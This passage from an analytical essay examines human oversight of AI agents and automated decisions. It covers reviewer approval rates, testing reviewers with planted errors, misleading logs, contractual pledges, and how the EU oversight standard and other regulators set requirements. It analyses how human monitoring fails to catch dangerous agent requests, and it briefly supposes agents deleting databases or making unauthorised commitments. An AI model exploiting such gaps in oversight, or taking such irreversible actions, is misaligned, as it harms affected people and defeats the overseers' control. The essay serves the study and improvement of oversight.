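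Most of the courts in the seven cases did not defer in this way, but each time something had made the practice visible. Journalists had obtained Cigna's internal documents, Tesla had records of its customer's repeated lockouts, and the Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to produce evidence of its reviews. When Uber's account went unchallenged in 2021, the lower court accepted it. This fits the finding about unobservable attributes. However, the cases can't show how often judges defer, because an organisation whose paperwork satisfies everyone seldom ends up in a well-known case.

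Critics argue that the theory leaves out regulators. Gilad's *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) examines how British financial firms responded to the Treating Customers Fairly initiative. It finds that the regulator negotiated and sometimes fought with firms over what the phrase meant, rather than simply adopting their ideas, and that this affected how firms applied it. The British hiring inquiry looks more like this account, since the regulator doubted many employers' descriptions of their own tools.

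Deference also makes sense when a structure works. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, examines when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. For human oversight of AI, part of the answer is to measure whether the person overseeing the system catches errors.

### Two reviewers who approve 97 percent

Approval rates seem to measure human oversight. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests from an AI agent, five of which are dangerous, and each person refuses 30.

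| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safe requests refused | 25 of 995 | 29 of 995 |
| Approval rate | 97 percent | 97 percent |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0 | 4 |

The inattentive reviewer could lower her approval rate to 90 percent by refusing 70 more safe requests. She would look stricter but still approve the same four dangerous ones. Frequent overrides therefore do not prove good oversight either, as Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

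An auditor could reread the 30 refusals and find five dangerous requests among the first reviewer's and one among the second's. That difference would count against the second reviewer only if the auditor knew that she had also received five dangerous requests, because her refusals would look the same if she had received only one and refused it.

Rereading approvals is no easier, because a sample can miss rare errors. The inattentive reviewer approved 970 requests, four of them dangerous. An auditor who rereads 100 at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding none of the four. Sampling works better where errors are common, as they may be among insurance denials. The EDPS adds that sampling usually comes too late, after decisions have taken effect, and doesn't help people whose cases aren't selected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence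 is low.

### What planted errors can show

Now suppose that the auditor secretly adds ten requests known to be dangerous to each reviewer's queue and sets a pass mark of six. Say the attentive reviewer catches 90 percent of dangerous requests in the long run, and the inattentive one 20 percent. If X is the number caught and p the reviewer's catch rate, the chance of passing is:

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed from k = 6 to 10

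C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten requests the reviewer catches. The chance of passing is about 0.6 percent when p is 0.2 and about 99.8 percent when p is 0.9. Ten planted requests can therefore distinguish between these two reviewers, which a thousand ordinary approvals could not do.

The formula makes the doubtful assumptions that every planted request is equally hard to spot and that catching one doesn't affect the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, but the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. An examiner could therefore make almost any workforce look careful or careless by planting easy or hard errors.

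The experiment also suggests that seeing an obvious failure can make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If planted errors work the same way, an auditor who immediately tells reviewers about each error they miss will get a score on the next one that overstates how attentive the reviewers usually are. Immediate feedback is good for training, but a test of everyday attention should space the errors out and hold back the results.

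Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Catching 160 of 200 narrows that range to between 74 and 85 percent. A small test is therefore enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two fairly good ones.

Preparation also takes an expert's time. If each dangerous request takes half an hour to write and make sure it can't take effect, ten will take five hours. An office can reuse them across a hundred caseworkers until the caseworkers start warning one another. Reading ten extra requests adds only 1 percent to each caseworker's work but triples the number of dangerous requests she sees, which may make her more alert than usual. The auditor also has to count the safe requests the caseworker refuses.

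A test that plants errors for a reviewer to catch can include only errors that someone has thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that designers build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. A good score therefore shows that a reviewer catches the kinds of error in the test, and perhaps similar ones.

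### Weighing the three readings

Most oversight policies only describe a role for a person. Green reviewed 41 policies on algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, 14 emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. An agency could satisfy most such rules without showing that its staff catch errors. Green argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

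Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that make a product sound greener than it is. A stated procedure is easy to check, and staff need one to know what their employer expects. But on its own it is almost worthless as proof that anyone is overseeing the system.

Observed practice is harder to fake and has exposed the worst neglect in these cases. Its first weakness is that logs often leave out the facts that matter. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log of actions, times and permissions can't establish whether a person was able to intervene unless it also shows that someone had the authority to override the system at that moment and enough time to do so. At UnitedHealth's subsidiary, a log without those details might record that a care coordinator could disagree with the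 software, but not that she reportedly risked discipline for doing so. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving expert panels different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

Careful work can also look like idleness in logs. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, compared with 42.5 percent among those who missed it. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Time spent was therefore a better sign of careful review than typing, and an employer who rewarded the reviewers who typed most steadily would have favored those who missed the defect.

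Even the time spent on reviews can be misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a display they built to show a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A log would record shorter reviews, which an inspector might mistake for growing neglect.

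Observed practice has another weakness, which all seven cases share. If an inspector compares a reviewer only with her colleagues, the whole office can become careless without anyone standing out, so the inspector needs to check the logs against a benchmark from outside the office.

Testing how well reviewers catch dangerous requests can provide a standard, provided the pass mark is based on the harm and not on average performance. In the example with five dangerous requests in every 1,000, an organisation that can tolerate only one getting through needs reviewers who catch at least 80 percent. A manual or an approval rate would not show whether they do. If staff can't reach that mark even with a lighter workload and better screens, the organisation should change the system or stop using it for that task.

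Testing also avoids the false reassurance of asking reviewers how they did. Of the missed hidden defects for which participants had rated their confidence, 79 percent had a rating of four or five out of five.

A reviewer can catch most of an AI's errors and still make the overall result worse. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro's review of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decisions, while creative tasks showed gains. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 of those errors but also reverses 60 correct decisions raises the total to 70 errors. Tests of the reviewer should therefore also measure the results that the person and the system produce together.

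The amount of review an organisation needs also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A rule requiring people to check a third of cases would have been enough for the second system but not the first.

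Capability fits the purpose of oversight best, but the evidence about it is incomplete. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most empirical research on overseeing AI uses controlled, mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. A reviewer who does well in a laboratory may do worse at work, late in the week and with a target to meet. Tests during ordinary work are more convincing, and logs can be used to check whether test days resembled other days.

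Green would require an agency to produce empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm. The EDPS also wants the design of oversight to be based on evidence. It describes a proposal by Laux that would have organisations publish the results of testing their oversight. Few of the organisations in these cases could have published such results.

### Who can undo the harm, and who suffers it

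A decision needs less attention beforehand if someone can reverse it. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, and an insurer can repay a bill, though it can't give a patient back the weeks of rehabilitation she missed. A programmer can undo an agent's edits but may not be able to restore a database it deleted. Mistakes are also harder to reverse once their effects reach outside the organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation can't act alone to take back a binding commitment its agent has made to another company, or data its agent has sent there. It has to rely on the other company's cooperation, the contract or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agent.

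How reversible a mistake is doesn't explain what the authorities did, though it would be a good basis for deciding how much oversight to require. Killing someone is the least reversible mistake in the table, yet the rules on targeting are among the vaguest.

Who bears the harm explains more of the differences. Coding agents often endanger the user's own files, which may be one reason regulators have left the approval settings to the companies. Job applicants, patients and pedestrians did not choose the system that hurt them, and they could complain or sue. For decades, though, a patient suing her doctor had to show that the doctor had departed from what other doctors did. No court regularly hears claims over people killed in air strikes. The pattern resembles Edelman and colleagues' finding about plaintiffs without clout, although seven cases are too few to establish it.

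Driving suggests that overseers can stop paying attention even when they are in danger themselves. Danger gives them a reason to watch, but doesn't make it easier to keep watching when almost nothing happens. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, as the EDPS recounts.

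Danger can also push the overseer towards the wrong answer. The Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, which a Patriot battery depends on. If the alarm had been real, the battery's crew could have died if they held fire. For employees, the danger is usually to their jobs. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, who were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had told them to.

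Whether the overseer is at risk matters more when deciding who may lower the standard. A programmer who turns off the prompts on her own computer can accept the danger to her own work, if she understands it, but she can't accept danger on behalf of the customers whose records the agent might delete.

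## Who should decide what counts as oversight

Those customers have no say in how the programmer sets up her agent, just as benefit claimants have no say in how the caseworker's screen works. Someone else has to decide how much human attention their cases get, and the table compares eight candidates for that role.

| Candidate | Source of authority | What it knows | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
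| Users in aggregate | Their right to accept risks to themselves | What the work is like and which checks get in the way | Checking less saves them time |
| Vendors, through defaults | Control of their own product | Usage data that outsiders rarely see | Products that need less checking sell better |
| Standards bodies | In the EU, a request from the European Commission and its later approval | Engineering practice | Many of their experts work for companies that will use the standard |
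| Regulators | Powers under a statute | Complaints, inspections and how firms compare | They rely on firms for information, and may defend what they once approved |
| Courts | A constitution or treaty | One dispute in detail | Little direct stake, but they see only the cases that someone brings |
| Legislatures | Election | What voters will accept | Lobbying, and credit for passing rules that others must make work |
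| Contracting parties | Mutual consent | The price and risks of their own deal | They can agree to risks that fall on someone else |
| People affected by decisions | They suffer the harm | What a wrong decision costs | They may want more checking than is worth its cost |

### What users and vendors can settle

People who approve hundreds of prompts a week know things about the work that no committee does. If nearly all of them ignore a check, it is probably badly designed. But a user who clicks "approve" is answering one request, not giving an opinion about what the law should require. A user who wants fewer and clearer prompts can't say so by clicking, so her approval is counted the same as that of someone who has stopped reading. Even if most users sincerely agreed to a risk, they could accept it only for themselves, not for other people.

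Vendors have better information than regulators and can act on it quickly. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default a week after announcing it, whereas a regulator would probably have taken much longer to make the same improvement. However, Anthropic also chose which data to publish and whose performance its classifier had to beat, and it had already cited its usage data in its submission to NIST. Letting a vendor make these choices is acceptable for a product setting, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a bank has met its duty to a customer who never saw the setting.

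### Putting a price on oversight

A company that buys AI-assisted work can demand proof of oversight in its contract. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that until late 2027, contracts are the only way to settle whether a human fallback is real. Bauer reads Article 14 of the AI Act as a capability standard, but thinks regulators can't verify that capability any better than customers can, because both see only procedures such as training. A seller can make its promise of oversight credible by agreeing to pay if the work fails, since a seller with careless reviewers would have to pay too often.

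The payment has to exceed the customer's loss, because she can't always prove that the work failed. In Bauer's model, the pledge L compensates her fully only if

L ≥ v / θ

where v is the value at stake and θ is the chance of establishing a failure. If v is €10,000 and she can prove half of all failures, the seller must pledge at least €20,000. Failures become harder to prove when the AI that checks the work shares an underlying model with the AI that produced it, since both may make the same mistake. If that lowers θ to 0.4, the pledge rises to €25,000.

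Courts may refuse to enforce a pledge that large. In England, since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a clause is an unenforceable penalty if the payment is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. Bauer's model has two stable outcomes. In the first, courts accept maintaining human oversight as a legitimate interest, so careful sellers can make large pledges, and the market shows that customers value oversight. In the second, courts enforce only ordinary compensation, so careful sellers can't stand out, and courts see no such interest to protect. Bauer puts the United States and Austria in the second outcome and thinks England could end up in either.

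Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised this interest. Bauer chose the model's values to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data. A proof checker has verified the core mathematics but can't verify how judges behave. Bauer discloses founding and running a compliance advisory firm, and such firms could gain work if companies relied more on these clauses.

A more basic limit of contracts as a source of public standards is that the person who needs protection is often not a party to them. If a software supplier's reviewers miss an error in a loan decision, the supplier might compensate the bank while the rejected borrower gets nothing. Health insurance members are parties to their contracts, but they don't write the terms.

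The people affected by these decisions know the harm a mistake can do, so they have a strong claim to be heard on what counts as oversight. It would be hard to leave the whole question to them, though, because they disagree among themselves. A claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refused would want a slow and careful reading, while one waiting for rent money may prefer a quick answer. Many also don't know that software had any part in their case.

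### How a technical standard gains legal force in the EU

Under the AI Act, much of the detail will come from engineers. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that the European Commission requests from a recognised standards organisation to support an EU law. For AI, the work falls to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, through a joint committee called JTC 21. The procedure has four main steps:

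1. The Commission requests the standards. It did this for AI in 2023 and issued an amended request in 2025, which covers human oversight.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

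Article 40 then requires authorities to presume that a system built to the standard meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (the *presumption of conformity*). Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance by other means, so most will probably follow it. An authority can still challenge the presumption with evidence, and Article 82 lets it act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

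The presumption covers the system, not the deployer's duties under Article 26. The hypothetical benefits office could therefore buy software that authorities presume to be compliant and still break the law by giving its caseworker too many files.

The Commission has completed the procedure at least once. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), it announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to EN 18286, a standard on quality management. The standard had failed its public enquiry in January because too few national bodies were in favour and those bodies represented too small a population. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments.

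As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own *common specifications*, which create the same presumption. It can do so if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not match the request, or give too little attention to fundamental rights. It must also have published no suitable standard and expect none within a reasonable time. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

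In the meantime, the Commission might issue guidance. Article 96 requires it to write guidelines on applying the Act, including the requirements for high-risk systems, and to take account of harmonised standards and the state of the art. Guidelines carry some weight with national authorities, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes of the draft guidelines on classification. But they don't create a presumption of conformity. The Spanish agency AESIA already plans to revise its oversight guide as the guidelines and standards develop.

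The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means, usually when a national court sends it a question. That protects against a standard that misreads Article 14, but a dispute can take years to arise and reach the Court. Until then, companies would build their products around the standard, and offices would plan their staffing around those products.

### The draft standard on human oversight

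In early 2026 the draft standard EN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since split it up. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight. The German standards body DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its notice *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells the draft for €105.20 or more. No results from the comment period appear to be public.

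According to its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) asks providers to identify risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", and has a clause for cases where no person could intervene in real time. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention when an alert sounds, and review afterwards. Other clauses deal with overloaded overseers, with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and with keeping the two reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other.

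If the final standard accepts review afterwards for a wide range of systems, it will endorse the change already made with coding agents, from approving each action to checking the results. That would be reasonable where someone can undo a mistake. The draft also limits the risk that providers may leave to deployers, which could narrow the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues found between Articles 14 and 26.

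Its clause on "testing for automation bias" goes further than Article 14, which only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. A test could show whether people who use the screen follow wrong recommendations. A provider could satisfy a weak version of the clause by quizzing five colleagues, so its effect depends on whether providers have to test real users under a normal workload and on what result counts as a pass.

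The Commission's checklist may help, because it calls for reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But under the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design, not a company's competence or resources. A standard could therefore make the software withhold the "approve" button until the caseworker opens the file, but it could not easily require her office to hire a second caseworker. Drafters are also supposed to avoid interpreting the law, which is hardly possible here because any pass mark for an oversight test is an interpretation of "effectively".

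CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for urgent AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) call "an exceptional and temporary measure". If they do this with the oversight draft, a well-founded objection to the automation-bias test could go unaddressed until the second version, while the first already protects providers.

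The timetable is tight. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal almost nine months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, the oversight standard would get there in July 2027, about five months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

### Who writes it

JTC 21's Working Group 4 drafts the oversight standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a project that funds standards experts, lists Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai as convenors and Eva Marečková as another expert. Outsiders can't easily find out who else takes part or who they work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

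Official descriptions of the membership have changed. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry, and called this "a functional feature of standards". A year later, citing a survey from spring 2025, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

That survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible people, and ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 came from outside industry, their share of the whole committee could be from 38 to 63 percent, depending on who did not respond. The "independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount also does not measure influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a charity sends someone when it can.

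Four organisations receive EU funding to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, and all four follow JTC 21. ETUC, which represents workers, receives about €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields. National bodies hold the votes. CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, so ETUC would have about €11,000 per expert if it put one on every national committee. In a presentation at an event run by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC said it didn't have 34 experts to do this, and described its right to give an opinion on drafts as having "limited teeth".

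### Whether private bodies should write public rules

The Court of Justice has made it harder to treat these standards as a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier over crushed rock that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The judges held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission publishes its reference, so they could interpret it. They also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the rock was of merchantable quality under Irish contract law. By the same logic, a company whose oversight screen meets the future standard could still lose a contract case.

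Eight years later, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profits won access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, that the Commission had refused to release because of copyright. The judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

Many legal scholars think the difficulty goes beyond access. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would arguably happen in standard-setting, in bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Others cite the *Meroni* doctrine, which prevents EU institutions from handing broad discretion to outside bodies. Defenders of this system answer that standards are voluntary and that the Commission checks each one before it has any legal effect. That defence is more convincing for a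 standard on bolt strength than for one on human oversight, because deciding how many errors a reviewer may miss also determines how much risk claimants must accept.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

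CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a draft through the public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, including a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission defended the drafting by saying it needs industry's expertise. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the drafting, because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI.

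The Commission is right that a committee without AI developers would write a worse standard. That is a reason to include people with conflicts of interest, but the committee would lose no expertise by naming their employers. The Commission also raised commercial objections. It said it had to refuse access to the committee's preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the standardisers' commercial interests, and that someone would have to assess how disclosing the membership would affect their business model. The public enquiry is useful, but a reader who sees a weak test in the draft can't find out who asked for it.

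The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that the 2024 judgment therefore does not require their release. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the judges took no position on minutes or participant lists. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. The complainants had not shown that the Commission broke its duties, but the Ombudsman evidently thought the process should change.

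### British, American and international routes

The United Kingdom is leaving the decision to its data protection regulator, the ICO. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft guidance on meaningful involvement will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts must take such a code into account where relevant, although breaching it is not itself unlawful. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally requires the regulator to show a draft code to a panel that includes people likely to be affected by the code, or their representatives. This gives them a more direct role than they have in a European enquiry run through national standards bodies.

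A regulator can demand logs, compare firms and revise its position as products change, which no court or legislature can do as easily. It can also neglect the job, as New York City did with its law on hiring tools.

American agencies often interpret a statute in guidance, as the FDA did for clinical software. They can usually revise guidance faster than a binding rule, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. NIST, which in early 2026 asked for comments on the security of AI agents, does not regulate companies, and its frameworks are voluntary.

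Legislatures can give a voluntary document legal weight by referring to it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can have a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI. Advice from NIST on how people should supervise agents could gain legal force in the same way. Companies that comment on a voluntary framework may therefore be helping to write a future legal defence.

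Courts are more independent than agencies and can make both sides produce evidence, but they must wait until someone suffers harm and sues. The Luxembourg stage of *James Elliott* alone ran from 2014 to October 2016. Bauer notes that a revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, helps claimants by adding disclosure duties and presuming a defect in some technically complex cases. Even so, a court decides only whether one company did enough, and other companies have to guess what the ruling means for a different screen.

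Legislatures have the best claim to decide who must bear a risk so that someone else can save time or money. But they tend to settle on words such as "meaningful", which others then have to define, and they can't rewrite a statute each time a vendor changes a default setting. They should therefore specify whom a check is meant to protect and how much harm is acceptable, and let a regulator choose the tests.

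Governments may also try to settle the principle internationally. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Such an agreement could discourage companies from running their systems from the country with the weakest requirements. But states in Geneva reached agreement on autonomous weapons partly by deleting the details. A promise to "keep control" would not determine whether someone who approves 97 percent of requests is in control.

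### Ratifying a practice in the open

An authority that accepts a common practice as compliant should do so deliberately and on evidence others can examine. A regulator is the best body to make this decision, because it can compel firms to hand over evidence and a court can overrule it. Existing proposals contain parts of a workable procedure.

A regulator deciding what counts as oversight would begin with data. Anthropic has urged NIST to encourage other developers to publish figures on how people supervise their agents, and Bode and Watts want armed forces to disclose how they operate. Laux has proposed that organisations publish the results of testing their oversight. The regulator would need all of this, because approval rates without test results could make a careless workforce look efficient. Some details should stay confidential, since a list of the dangerous commands that a classifier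 misses would also help attackers.

Next, the regulator could publish the vendor's evidence and invite comments before treating a default as compliant. No organisation discussed here has proposed this step, which is inferred from existing consultations. The consultation could last twelve weeks, the time countries have to vote and comment in a European enquiry, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Vendors would object that their software changes faster than that. They could still ship the new default, but a deployer could not rely on it as proof of compliance until the consultation ended. Companies could also flood the consultation with comments, so the regulator should have to answer the arguments rather than count the submissions.

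Independent testing has more support. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and AESIA has described how to test overseers with deliberate errors. That someone other than the vendor should choose the errors and set the pass mark is a further inference from Anthropic's use of the average user as its benchmark.

Suppose a regulator decides that benefits caseworkers must catch at least 80 percent of wrong recommendations. If it tests them by planting 200 errors across several offices, it should require about 170 catches. A workforce whose true rate was exactly 80 percent would reach 170 by luck only about one time in 20. A vendor could fairly object that some adequate workforces would fail. With fewer planted errors, the regulator would have to fail more adequate workforces or accept more inadequate ones.

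Approval should also expire, perhaps after two years or whenever the vendor substantially changes the screen or the model. This too is an inference from how European standards work now. After the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, but the standard keeps its effect unless the Commission acts. With an expiry date, the vendor would have to show that the practice still works, instead of others having to show that it doesn't. Repeated testing would be hardest on small vendors, so the regulator could let several of them share a test if they use the same interface.

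People affected by decisions need a part in this before the regulator approves anything. Corporate Europe Observatory's demands would let them see who is writing the standard, and the British panel would give some of them a seat. A stronger version, again an inference, would let a claimants' organisation submit errors for the test and demand a new test if it found a pattern of wrongful refusals. It might know, for instance, that the benefits software keeps misreading the income of people who work irregular shifts, an error that neither the vendor nor the caseworker would think to plant.
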